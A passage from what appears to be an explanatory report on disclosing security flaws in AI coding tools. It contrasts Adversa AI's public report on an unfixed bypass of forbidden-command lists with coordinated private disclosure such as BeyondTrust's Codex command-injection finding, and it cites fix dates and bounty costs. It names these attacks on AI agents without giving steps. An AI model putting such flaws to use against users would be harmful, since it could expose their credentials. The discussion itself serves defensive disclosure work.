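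The drawback is that criminals could read the code at the same time as the researchers. Adversa AI also published its report while it believed the flaw was still unfixed, so for a while anyone who read the report knew how to attack users who hadn't. Adversa AI advised users not to rely on their lists of forbidden commands until Anthropic released a fix.

An organisation can get most of the benefit without a leak by inviting outsiders to test its product and report privately. The timeline in BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* shows that OpenAI released a first fix on 23 December 2025 and more in January 2026. OpenAI let BeyondTrust publish on 5 February, after users had the fixes. Private reports can also be cheap. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500, and Hacktron said its wider two-month project on the image flaw had cost less than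 $3,000 in AI usage, not counting the three researchers' work.

Invited testers may still miss flaws they could find only by reading the source code, so the organisation should show the code to some of them under a confidentiality agreement. It also has to install the resulting fixes, which Discourse had not done for its image software.
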